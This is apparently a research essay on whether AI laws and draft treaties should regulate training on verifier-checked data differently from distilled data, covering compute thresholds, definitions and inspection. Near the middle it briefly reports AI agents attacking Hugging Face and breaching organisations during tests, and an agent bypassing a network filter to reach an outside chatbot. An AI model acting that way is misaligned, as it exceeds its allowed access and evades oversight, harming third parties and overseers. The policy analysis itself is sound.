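Song and colleagues then trained models on the answers the models themselves had approved, and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, for models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Accuracy with one or a few attempts improved, but pass@k fell for large k, perhaps because the models had rejected right answers that they rarely produced. Some of the early gain also came from learning the expected answer format. These were base models from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold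 for current reasoning models.

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested a much stricter form of self-judging on newer models that had already been through post-training. They took questions in mathematics, science and programming from an OpenThoughts dataset and ignored the answers supplied with them. For each question, the model wrote eight solutions and put each one through three checks:

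1. The model reads the solution, guesses what the question was, and compares its guess with the real question.
2. It looks for errors in the facts and logic.
3. It decides whether the answer is correct.

The model repeated each check five times, and a solution joined the training set only if it passed every time.

After training on these solutions, the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model improved from 59.3 to 69.3 per cent on the 2026 AIME and from 39.3 to 46.0 per cent on another mathematics competition. Its average gains were 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming. Versions with 0.6 and 8 billion weights also improved on average in all three subjects, by between 2 and 5 points. With a looser check, in which the 4-billion-weight model only judged whether each solution was correct, again five times, its average gain in mathematics was 4.9 points. Training on unfiltered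 solutions made it worse at programming.

Lee and Liang applied the same checks directly to the test questions without training the model. This could take up to 168 calls to the model per question, and the 4-billion-weight version scored 68.0 and 45.3 per cent on the two competitions. The trained student did slightly better with one call per question. It clearly beat its teacher's first attempt, but it had mostly learned to do quickly what the teacher could already do with a lot of checking.

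Lee and Liang ran only one round, so their results don't show whether the gains would continue after the two or three rounds at which Song and colleagues saw them stop. They also used other tests with known answers to choose which version of each trained model to keep, so the process was not completely free of outside checks. Some of the starting scores are odd. Before training, the 8-billion-weight model scored lower than the 4-billion-weight one on both programming tests, and the smallest model scored higher than both on a very hard set of expert questions. Factors such as answer format or length may therefore have affected the scores, and training could have improved those as well as the reasoning.

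### Where "verifier-grounded" stops fitting

Answer keys, simulators and human-written tests can be wrong, but they are independent of the teacher's judgment. Majority voting and self-judging rely on that judgment, so the teacher's most consistent mistakes are the most likely to pass. Both methods can still produce a better student, but calling their output verifier-grounded would hide this main risk.

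A second model used as a judge is harder to classify because, although it doesn't consult the teacher, it may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers from models in general, but 70 per cent of the wrong answers from one particular teacher. If that teacher is right 20 per cent of the time, and the judge accepts 95 per cent of its right answers, about 25 per cent of the kept answers will be right, rather than the 70 per cent you would predict from the judge's performance on models in general.

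Many systems also mix sources of verification. A teacher may write some of the tests for its own programs, a judge may have a reference answer, and a developer may use a few known answers to decide when to stop training on a majority vote. A check's independence from the teacher is therefore a matter of degree. A useful check must also distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, which a coin toss cannot do (its J is zero) even though it is completely independent of the teacher.

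A developer can estimate how useful a check is by asking experts to mark a sample of the teacher's answers, then calculating what share of the right and wrong ones the check accepts. The sample should include many hard problems, where false acceptances do the most damage. The developer also needs to draw new samples during training, because a check that accepts 1 per cent of the original model's wrong answers may accept far more after RLVR has rewarded the kinds of mistake the check misses.

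## How laws and draft agreements define the covered work

Six laws and draft agreements on advanced AI define the work they cover in some detail, but none has a rule that depends on whether a verifier checked the training data. Some of the definitions still affect checked and unchecked data to different degrees, mostly because of how they count computation.

Three of the six are proposals for international agreements. In 2023, Miotti proposed a cap on computing power. The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the treaty draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would restrict research as well. The other three are laws: the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act. The laws give developers of large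 models duties such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents, but set no upper limit on training.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the AI Act, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two state laws. The table gives the main thresholds.

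| Text | Training computation (FLOP) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's proposal | above 10<sup>21</sup> | The developer must show that it follows safety rules |
| | above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |
| Scher and colleagues' proposal | above 10<sup>22</sup> | Inspectors must approve the run and its methods |
| | above 10<sup>23</sup>, for post-training | Prohibited |
| | above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |
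| EU AI Act | above 10<sup>23</sup> | The model usually counts as general-purpose, with duties of documentation |
| | above 10<sup>25</sup> | The law presumes a systemic risk, which the developer must assess and reduce |
| California and New York | above 10<sup>26</sup> | The model counts as a "frontier model", with duties of disclosure |

Such figures go out of date as methods improve. At the slowest rate of progress cited in *The Closing Window* (2026), a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and at the fastest rate, in less than 14 months.

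### Which research the proposals restrict

Article IV of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues limits training runs, and Article VIII limits research. A company that applies ordinary rejection sampling to a new set of problems is only training a model, so Article IV applies. If its staff look for a better way to choose the problems or check the answers, they are also doing research, and Article VIII may apply however small their experiments are.

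Article VIII restricts improvements to the training of general-purpose AI systems if they would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or dramatically reduce the computation needed to build such systems. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, repeats this wording. An international body would class each restricted topic as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. The article does not mention synthetic data, but it would restrict a new way to copy a teacher model or check its answers if the method increased capabilities or reduced computation enough.

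Article II of the draft defines "methods used to create frontier models" to include data curation and data generation, along with network architectures and reinforcement-learning algorithms. The definition covers both imitation data and verifier-grounded data without distinguishing them, since producing either is data generation and discarding wrong answers is data curation. It excludes methods that do not change a model's weights, such as prompting. FunSearch, which improved programs while its language model stayed the same, seems to fall outside the definition until someone trains a model on those programs. However, Article VIII does not use this defined term, so the definition doesn't settle which research the agreement restricts.

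Article VIII also exempts research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, provided that it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Research on a system like AlphaGeometry would probably qualify, because AlphaGeometry can only work on geometry problems in its own formal language. A general language model trained to write machine-checked proofs is a harder case. Its developer could describe the work as scientific discovery, but the exemption would depend on whether the training also makes the model better at other things. Almost no direct evidence exists on this, and an official would have to decide before anyone had run the experiment.

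The book's treaty draft is much broader. The definitions in *Article II* describe the methods used to create frontier models in the same words, but here *Article VIII* relies on them. *Article VIII* restricts any improvement to those methods, significant or not, that would improve "model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use", with no exemption for particular applications. It also restricts all research into types of AI other than machine learning.

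If a university group found a way to remove duplicate solutions that raised a student model's accuracy by half a point, the book's draft would restrict that research, while the draft by Scher and colleagues probably would not. The book's draft would also restrict a company's work on a new form of distillation that makes a chatbot cheaper to run but no more capable, because that work improves the efficiency of deployment. Both drafts can cover research on copying a model, but the book's draft covers it even when the copy is no better than its teacher.

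Miotti defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in algorithms or techniques that either improves capabilities or reduces the computation, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI. Better verification or better copying would count if it had either effect. But no article of the treaty uses the term, and the treaty would not restrict such research. Member states would meet at least once a year to review the cap, because dangerous systems are expected to need less computation as methods improve.

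### Approved methods

The distinction between copied and checked data could most easily enter Scher and colleagues' draft through its list of approved techniques. A training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP may use only techniques on this list. The developer must hand over the training code, give supervised access to the training data and estimate the run's computation. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing.

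The draft does not specify which techniques belong on the list. The international body could approve distillation and leave out RLVR, or approve both, without changing the agreement's definitions. It could also exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles or medical technology, and allow some of them to exceed the 10<sup>24</sup> limit.

Inspectors would find RLVR easier to recognise than rejection sampling. In RLVR, the training code has to call the verifier, because the verdict sets the reward. In rejection sampling, the developer may finish generating and checking the solutions months before training begins, in which case inspectors would see ordinary training code and a file of solutions. If every solution in the file is right, a verifier could have removed the wrong ones, or a very good teacher could have made no mistakes. Inspectors can request further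 documents, but the code that generated the data is not on the draft's list of things a developer must always supply.

The compute limit also depends on the student's starting point. Scher and colleagues treat any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, which has the lower limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A developer improving an existing model with RLVR would face that limit. A developer who distilled the same model into a new student, starting from random weights, would be pre-training and could use up to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, ten times as much. The lower limit is meant to prevent large modifications to powerful models whose weights are already public and can't be recalled.

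### Whether generating the data counts

The effect of a limit on training computation depends greatly on whether the computation that produced the data counts as training. The Commission's guidelines give a common approximation for the number of operations needed to train a large language model, 6PD, where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Generating text takes roughly a third as many operations per token, or 2PD for D tokens, because the model runs without updating its weights.

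Suppose a teacher and its student each have 30 billion weights, and the developer wants one 5,000-token solution for each of a million problems. The teacher writes one solution per problem for imitation data. For verifier-grounded data, it writes 64, and the developer keeps one that passes the check.

| | Imitation data | Verifier-grounded data |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions written | 1 million | 64 million |
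| FLOP to write them | 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| FLOP to train on 1 million | 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Total | 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

If only the training counts, the two students use equal computation, and both are far below the 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP threshold where monitoring begins in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. If everything counts, the student trained on verified data needs about 17 times as much computation and exceeds that threshold.

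Their definition of a training run does not clearly settle whether generating the training data counts as part of the run. It covers any computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", including reinforcement learning and iterative self-play. In RLVR, the model's attempts and the updates to its weights alternate within a single process, so the attempts probably count. The same reasoning would include AlphaZero's practice games, which used most of its hardware. But in rejection sampling, the teacher's weights do not change while it writes the solutions. On a literal reading, the developer has run one model and then separately trained another.

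The difference would matter because Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep using existing models. One enforcement method they suggest is connecting a data centre's chips with slow cables, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Such a data centre could still write the 64 million solutions. The student could then be trained on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. According to MIRI, that is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues calculate that it would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so at the same speed it would train the student in this example in about 16 hours.

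Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring how people use existing models is much harder than detecting the training of new ones. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to contribute much to superintelligence. That may change, and they warn that monitoring becomes harder the longer capabilities advance before an agreement. The international body could interpret "training run" more broadly, or ban the research behind a new way of generating data.

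Miotti's treaty fits the wider count better because it bases its caps on the computation required to *develop* a system, and it defines computation to include the processing power used to run models as well as to train them.

None of the proposals addresses the verifier's computation. This hardly matters for Lean or a test suite, because they can run on ordinary processors and few of their steps are floating-point operations. But when the verifier is a language model, checking can take a large share of the total computation. In the strictest method that Lee and Liang tested, the model checked each of its own solutions up to 15 times.

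### The European rule

Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the law's articles, includes "synthetic data generation" in the computation used for training, together with pre-training and fine-tuning. The European Commission applies this to discarded data as well, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the computation for all 100.

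In the example above, the developer would count 2.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for the verifier-grounded data and 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> for the imitation data. The rule counts the most compute per kept solution on problems the teacher rarely solves, because those take the most attempts. The count doesn't depend on why samples were selected, so a developer that kept the ten samples its own model rated highest, with no independent check, would count the same amount.

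This wide count applies only to the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold for systemic risk. For the lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup>, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, the guidelines count only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". This wording, which is close to that of Scher and colleagues, seems to exclude solutions that a teacher wrote beforehand, so a developer can have two correct totals for the same model.

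The guidelines also list computation that developers need not count even at the higher threshold, and several of the items concern teachers and verifiers:

- The cost of training the teacher. A student may learn from a model that took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, and its developer counts only the cost of generating the teacher's answers and training the student.
- The cost of training a separate model to predict rewards. The guidelines don't specify whether running that model as a judge counts, but their general rule is to include all computation that contributes to the new model's capabilities.
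- The cost of generating synthetic data that is open to the public, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text.
- Failed experiments in data generation, and research whose only result is that people learn better methods.

The first item is awkward to apply to expert iteration. STaR retrained the original model in every round, so each intermediate model only generated training data for the next one. If those models count as teachers in distillation, the developer can leave out the compute used to train them but must include the compute used to generate their solutions. The guidelines apply the exclusion even when teacher and student are the same model, which seems to support this reading, but they do not discuss repeated rounds. The exclusion for public data is also easy to exploit. Read literally, it would let a company publish its verified solutions and then leave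 the compute used to produce them out of its total.

The Commission excludes the kind of research that the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, aims to restrict. The Commission wants to measure what went into one model, so it doesn't count a discovery that makes all later models cheaper to train. The draft would restrict such a discovery whether or not anyone had yet used it to train a large model.

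### New York's rule on distilled models

New York came closest to treating copied data as its own category. The first version of the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered smaller models made from them by "knowledge distillation". According to the law firm Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), this applied if the computation for distillation cost more than $5 million. The law defined distillation as supervised learning in which a larger model, or its output, helps train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

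That definition did not depend on whether a verifier had checked the training data. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs would meet the first part whether or not anyone had removed R1's wrong answers. A model that improved through RLVR on its own attempts would not meet it, because it has no larger teacher. The phrase about similar capabilities was hard to apply to a student that was much weaker than its teacher or had surpassed it. The law thus singled out training that mostly spreads existing abilities. This would have stopped developers from escaping their duties by releasing a smaller copy, which may have been the purpose.

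On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed an amended version of the law without the provision on distillation, Cooley reports. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with a new one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment also removed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the definition now mainly determines who has to publish and report.

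The New York State Senate's new text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. California's law, in force since January 2026, has nearly identical wording. Neither definition mentions distillation or synthetic data generation, although Recital 111 mentions the latter.

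This could lead to different results for very similar work. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and then spends 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> on RLVR, nearly all of it on the model's own attempts. The law names reinforcement learning, so the total is presumably 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, above the threshold. If the company instead spends 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> on generating solutions for rejection sampling and 0.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> on training with those that pass, it uses the same amount of computation. But if "computing for" fine-tuning means only the training itself, the total is 9.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, below the threshold.

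### The laboratories' own pauses

Developers defined the covered work differently when they paused some of their own training in the summer of 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) a two-week pause in OpenAI's reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. The company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the settings in which a model makes its attempts.

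The stated reasons were security and containment. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three organisations in misconfigured tests. During reinforcement learning, a model may use tools and reach other computers, whereas a student that trains on a stored file of solutions takes no actions until someone runs it. The danger therefore depends on what the model can reach, and using a verifier does not by itself create that danger. For example, a prover that can only send tactics to Lean also trains against a verifier but has little opportunity to attack anyone.

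OpenAI's next pause, in September, went beyond reinforcement learning to include evaluating and running its most capable models with tools, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI paused this work because an agent had got past a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

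## Whether restrictions should treat the two kinds differently

Nobody seems to have published a complete argument for regulating checked data more strictly than copied data. It would probably go like this:

1. Restrictions on AI research aim to stop the frontier from rising, where the frontier is the capability of the best existing system.
2. Copying a teacher cannot raise the frontier, because the teacher already exists.
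3. Training on checked data can raise it.
4. A restriction should be strictest on the activities that do most to defeat its aim.
5. Training on checked data therefore deserves a stricter rule than copying.

Most of this argument is unpublished, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports its second premise, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts that a limit on training computation alone would not pause progress. Most of the objections are also unpublished, so they have to be worked out from the evidence.

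### Stopping the frontier or stopping its spread

Many current proposals aim instead to keep a rival from catching up. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* calls this throttling and distinguishes it from pacing, which slows the frontier itself. Export limits on chips and measures against distillation are both forms of throttling.

For restrictions meant to slow a rival's progress, whether training data is copied from another developer's model matters more than whether a verifier checked it. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that Chinese companies and universities were using American models' answers to build training data. This could weaken the limits on chips, because a developer that copies abilities from a rival's model needs less computation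 of its own. If a Chinese company instead trained a model on its own machine-checked proofs, it would take nothing from an American model, and a rule against distillation would not apply.

Governments could set separate rules for copying and for frontier development, which would let them drop the first and keep the second. LawAI proposes a deal in which the United States would stop trying to slow China's AI development, and both countries would limit the pace of frontier development by banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

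The reply works only while the best models are not too dangerous to spread. Suppose models become catastrophically dangerous at 80 points on a capability scale. If the best model scores 70, a copy that scores 60 adds little danger. If the best scores 95, a copy that scores 85 is still dangerous, and many more people may be able to get it. *The Closing Window* points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. It also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to become so, which lowers the level at which copies matter. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before anyone trains such a model, partly because governments would otherwise have to control the use of models as well as their training. A lighter rule for copying therefore makes sense only if the stricter rule takes effect before such a model is trained.

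### Copying as a step towards a better model

A student that beats its teacher by copying usually remains far below the frontier. The chess models trained on weak players' games surpassed those players but not the best chess programs. Combining several teachers can produce a different result. If a company distilled the world's best mathematics model and the world's best programming model into one student that lost little in either field, that student could be the most capable system overall, even though the distillation used no verifier.

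Copying can also help by making attempts cheaper. The Straits Times notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities but can preserve selected skills in a model that costs less to run. Suppose a teacher solves a hard problem in 2 per cent of attempts at $1 each, and its distilled student solves it in 1 per cent of attempts at 10 cents each. A $10 budget buys 10 attempts from the teacher, with an 18 per cent chance of at least one success, or 100 attempts from the student, with a 63 per cent chance. If a verifier picks out the successes, the student will produce correct solutions to more than three times as many such problems for the same money. The company can then train its best model on those solutions.

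However, a law can't restrict everything that saves a developer money, since that would include cheap electricity. In the example with the $10 budget, the frontier rises only when the company trains its best model on the checked solutions, so a rule on that step could be enough. In the merger of two specialists, most of the new ability came from training the specialists. So the claim that copying can't raise the frontier is roughly right for a student with one teacher, provided that the law covers what developers do before and after the copying.

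### Checked data that changes little

A start-up might collect a frontier model's answers to programming problems, run tests, and remove the programs that fail. A student trained on the remaining programs would probably still be much weaker than the frontier model. Chan and colleagues found no significant gain from filtering when the teacher was strong. A rule triggered by the check would treat this start-up more severely than a competitor that skipped the tests, though their students might be almost equally capable.

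A company at the frontier is more likely to benefit from a check. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that even there, RLVR may only make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. But a government worried about dangerous uses should care about reliability. An attacker whose first failure alerts the defenders can't make hundreds of attempts, so a model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time is far more useful to them than one that succeeds 2 per cent of the time, even if both would eventually succeed.

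Training on checked data can produce a model more capable than any existing one, but most collections of checked data won't. This supports a stricter rule on checked data only for developers near the frontier, and mainly when they train on problems their best model usually fails to solve.

### Data with a mixed history

The training of the small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 combined checking outputs with copying a teacher. Many developers now do both, so it is hard to assign a pipeline to one category.

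A law based only on the last step would be easy to evade. A company could train a small model against a verifier on an undeclared cluster of chips, then train a large student on the small model's unfiltered answers in a declared data centre, and truthfully describe the large run as imitation. To prevent this, the law would also have to take into account how the teacher was trained. But most open reasoning models have been trained with RLVR, so a verifier has influenced even their unfiltered answers. A law that traced data all the way back would therefore put most new machine-written text in the stricter category.

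### What a strict rule would cost

Formal mathematics would lose the most from a strict rule on checked data, because provers such as AlphaProof can't train without a proof checker. The same tools can prove that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, or that a train's control software never sets two conflicting signals to green. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, suggests that an agreement might limit code to 5 per cent of a model's training data, to prevent models from automating AI research. Lean proofs are a kind of code, so such a limit could rule out a prover.

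Narrow scientific models often learn from simulators or experiments, so a rule based only on the presence of a verifier would also restrict much of the work on them unless it had exemptions like those in the MIRI draft.

The rule could delay the safety research that an agreement is meant to make time for. Finke considers letting a council of experts decide when to relax the limits, and suggests that it might ask for progress on AI with provable guarantees. Finke describes one research agenda in which Tegmark and Omohundro propose extracting an algorithm from a neural network's weights and then proving that the algorithm meets a safety requirement. Such proofs could be very long, and researchers would probably want automated provers to find them. An agreement that banned training better provers could therefore delay the evidence needed to end it.

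Stricter rules for checked data would also give companies a reason to check less. Suppose a company is training a model to write software for hospital drug pumps, and 800 of its 10,000 example programs calculate a dose wrongly. If removing those 800 moved the project into the stricter category, the company might leave them in.

Scher and colleagues accept large sacrifices because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. But they also want the restrictions on research to be as narrow as possible. Even someone who shares their view of the danger has reason to avoid a rule that takes up inspectors' time with drug pumps.

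### Five definitions and six cases

A law could define the more strictly regulated work in at least five ways:

- by origin, covering any student trained on another model's output
- by the verifier's independence, covering data selected or rewarded by a check that doesn't depend on the teacher's judgment
- by measured result, covering a student that scores above its teacher, or above the frontier
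- by total computation, covering training that exceeds a limit once the computation used to generate and check the data is included
- by generality, covering the training of any model that can do many unrelated tasks

The table applies them to six cases. In the first, a start-up trains a chatbot on a frontier model's raw answers, and in the second, only on the answers that pass tests. In the third, a leading company trains its general model on machine-checked proofs that the model found itself. In the fourth, a university group builds a generator like AlphaGeometry's, and in the fifth, a manufacturer trains a robot controller in a simulator. In the last, a company rewards a general model's reports when another language model scores them well against a rubric. The table compares measured result with the frontier, and total computation with the 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP at which monitoring begins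 in the MIRI draft. The entries are estimates for typical projects.

| Case | Origin | Independent verifier | Above the frontier | Total computation | General model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts | Covered | Not covered | Unlikely | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Transcripts filtered by tests | Covered | Covered | Unlikely | Possibly covered | Covered |
| General model, own checked proofs | Not covered | Covered | Possible | Probably covered | Covered |
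| AlphaGeometry-style generator | Not covered | Unclear | Only in its field | Not covered | Not covered |
| Robot controller in a simulator | Not covered | Covered | Only in its field | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| General model scored by rubric | Unclear | Unclear | Possible | Possibly covered | Covered |

#### Origin

A definition based on where the training data came from suits a law meant to stop model capabilities from spreading. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports on a letter in which technology companies define distillation as using one model's outputs "to help train or improve another". The companies oppose sweeping restrictions on distillation because every major laboratory uses it, and they want separate laws to deal with unlawful copying.

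Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, proposes a narrower rule for the United States, based on the method and scale of the copying. Existing law leaves gaps because American courts don't give copyright to text that a machine wrote, and a company's terms of service bind its customers but not someone who buys the answers from those customers. Tiwari finds a possible basis for this rule in a case about a website that offered insurance quotes. Anyone could look up a quote, but a competitor used a program to collect 43 million quotes, and an appeals court held that this was improper. Likewise, asking a chatbot a few questions might be lawful even if collecting millions of answers is not.

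In October 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would leave the definition of "AI distillation attacks" to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026), the institute would have 180 days to work with companies on the definition and to develop voluntary standards against such attacks.

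None of this would slow a leading company that trains on its own model's proofs. The law could cover that company by restricting all machine-written data, including a model's own output, but then it would no longer distinguish between copying a teacher's answers and training on answers a verifier has checked.

#### Independence of the verifier

A definition based on the verifier's independence follows the argument for a distinction most literally, but it covers the wrong projects. It includes the robot controller and the start-up that filtered its transcripts, neither of which is likely to raise the general frontier. It leaves out a company whose model judges its own answers, though Lee and Liang found that self-judging can produce a student that clearly beats the original model's first attempts. A company could therefore escape the stricter rule by replacing an answer key with its model's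 own judgments.

Other cases are hard to classify. AlphaGeometry's engine produces only correct proofs, so arguably it has no verifier. When a model grades answers against a rubric, the judge is separate from the student but may make the same mistakes. A court would have to decide how independent a verifier must be, and the answer could change during training as the student learns which errors the judge misses.

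#### Measured result

A restriction based on whether a model surpasses its teacher would cover far too much. For example, a robot controller that improves at all in its simulator has surpassed its teacher, which is its own earlier version. The frontier is a better standard because it matches the restriction's aim, and it would stay fixed under an agreement that halted development.

But nobody knows the result until training is well under way or finished. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects to bans defined by outcome, such as a ban on anything that could lead to human extinction, because the law has to act before the harm occurs. It recommends clear thresholds for earlier steps, like those in nuclear treaties. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but they limit computation because no one can confidently predict a model's capabilities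 before training it. Ordering the developer to delete the finished model may not help because, as *The Closing Window* argues, other countries may be unable to verify that every copy is gone.

Testing the model during training would solve part of the problem. The MIRI draft lets the international body request partly trained models from monitored runs, and pause a run if it sees worrying capabilities. This could catch a gradual improvement, but only if the tests reveal what the model can do.

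#### Total computation

Restrictions can capture much of the difference between the two kinds of data by counting the computation used to generate them, without considering whether a verifier was used. A developer that needs many attempts to find each correct solution uses more computation than one that copies a reliable teacher and needs only one answer per question. In the previous section's example, it used about 17 times as much.

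Google DeepMind's systems show how widely projects can differ in the compute they use. AlphaGeometry's generator ran on 100,000 processors for 72 hours. Even if each performed 10 billion countable operations per second, the total would be only 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Its language model was so small that training would have reached 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP only if the average proof had been about 110,000 tokens long. AlphaProof's main phase took 80,000 TPU-days. If each chip averaged 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, the total would be 6.9 × 10<sup>23</sup>, not far below the level at which the MIRI draft would prohibit a training run.

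AlphaProof also shows the main weakness of this definition. It used a great deal of computation but can only write Lean proofs, and a count of operations can't distinguish it from a general model that used the same amount.

#### Generality

*The Closing Window* argues that restrictions on research should ideally target work that increases general capabilities, so that people can keep the benefits of safer AI. That criterion would exempt the geometry generator and the robot controller, but it would cover both chatbots trained on transcripts, so it can't distinguish copied data from checked data either.

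A narrow model may also lead to a general method. AlphaGo Zero played only Go, but DeepMind soon applied almost the same training loop to chess and shogi, and later adapted it for AlphaProof. Under a law that covered only the trained model, regulators would have treated AlphaGo Zero as harmless. They could instead ask whether the training method works on unrelated tasks, but finding out would require an experiment that might itself be restricted.

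#### A combined definition

Generality and total computation work better as combined criteria than separately. A law could limit total computation only for general models and use tests during training as a further safeguard. It would probably cover the leading company's work on proofs, large projects that use rubrics, and a large merger of specialist models. It would leave out the geometry generator, the robot controller and most small copies. This seems the best option here for a restriction aimed at the frontier, though verifier use isn't one of its criteria. Knowing whether a verifier was used could still help inspectors set priorities, since a general model that trains on verdicts about problems it usually fails deserves more attention than one that copies an older chatbot.

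Such a law would still allow research that makes training more efficient, because a group could develop a better method in small experiments below the limit and publish it for others to use. An agreement meant to last would need a separate rule for that research.

### What inspectors could observe

Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research but doesn't try to define what should be restricted. What inspectors can check depends heavily on that definition. They could estimate total computation fairly easily in a declared data centre, using records of how many chips it has and how long they ran. They could assess a model's generality by giving it unrelated tasks.

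For training data, Scher suggests that an agreement could limit the amount of machine-written text, the models that may generate it, or the subjects it covers. Inspectors might use software that detects machine-written text. This software would help establish the data's origin but not whether the data had been checked, because a program in the data looks the same whether or not someone tested it. Inspectors would also need proof that the developer trained on the file it handed over. Scher cites proposed methods for this but says they are not ready for use.

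Inspectors with access to the teacher could also look for a filter by rerunning the teacher. Suppose a company declares that a file of solutions is a teacher's unfiltered output. The inspectors choose 200 of the problems and find that all 200 solutions in the file are right. Each time they run the teacher on the same problems, it gets about 90 per cent right. Without a filter, the chance of 200 right answers would be less than one in a billion. Scher and colleagues list rerunning declared work as a possible verification method. The company could disguise the filter by leaving in some wrong answers, or avoid the test by saying that it bought the file and doesn't know which model wrote it.

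Purchased data is a problem for any rule based on where data comes from. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that AI companies may be able to stop direct copying fairly easily but find it much harder to stop a competitor from buying other people's conversations with their models.

Software can also analyse chips' power use and memory traffic to distinguish training from running a finished model. However, generating solutions for rejection sampling would look much like answering customers' questions. Scher warns that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be hard to enforce by classifying chip activity. Inspectors could instead scan the questions and answers, and a million mathematics problems with 64 attempts at each would be conspicuous. But a developer could disguise the work, and scanning would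 give high confidence only if it covered nearly all the relevant chips.

Testing finished models could give inspectors a reason to investigate if a company's model improved sharply while its declared methods and computation stayed the same. Scher doesn't regard test scores as proof, because researchers can't reliably predict how a change in training will affect a model, and models are increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested.

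Small experiments are the hardest to observe. Scher considers a cluster of eight high-end chips effectively undetectable, and Barnett's catalogue suggests that many new methods need no more than that. But researchers would probably need a declared data centre to use a new method in a large training run, and inspectors there could review the training code for unapproved methods. Scher thinks this review would be especially valuable, although it can't stop a secret data centre from using the method.

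Much of the evidence would have to come from people. Scher recommends rewards and protection for whistleblowers, along with interviews and traditional intelligence work. An employee would know whether the company had filtered its data, even if the file didn't show it. Scher also expects criminal penalties to discourage most researchers, and guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level.

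### Research on verifiers and the use of verifiers

A company that runs Lean on its model's proofs is using a verifier, while a group that designs a way to check legal arguments, or trains a judge that makes fewer mistakes, is doing research on verifiers. There is a case for restricting the research more than the use, because one company's training run improves one model, but a published verifier could let every developer train on a new kind of task. Inspectors could also easily miss the research, since it may need few chips, and nobody can withdraw the idea once it is published.

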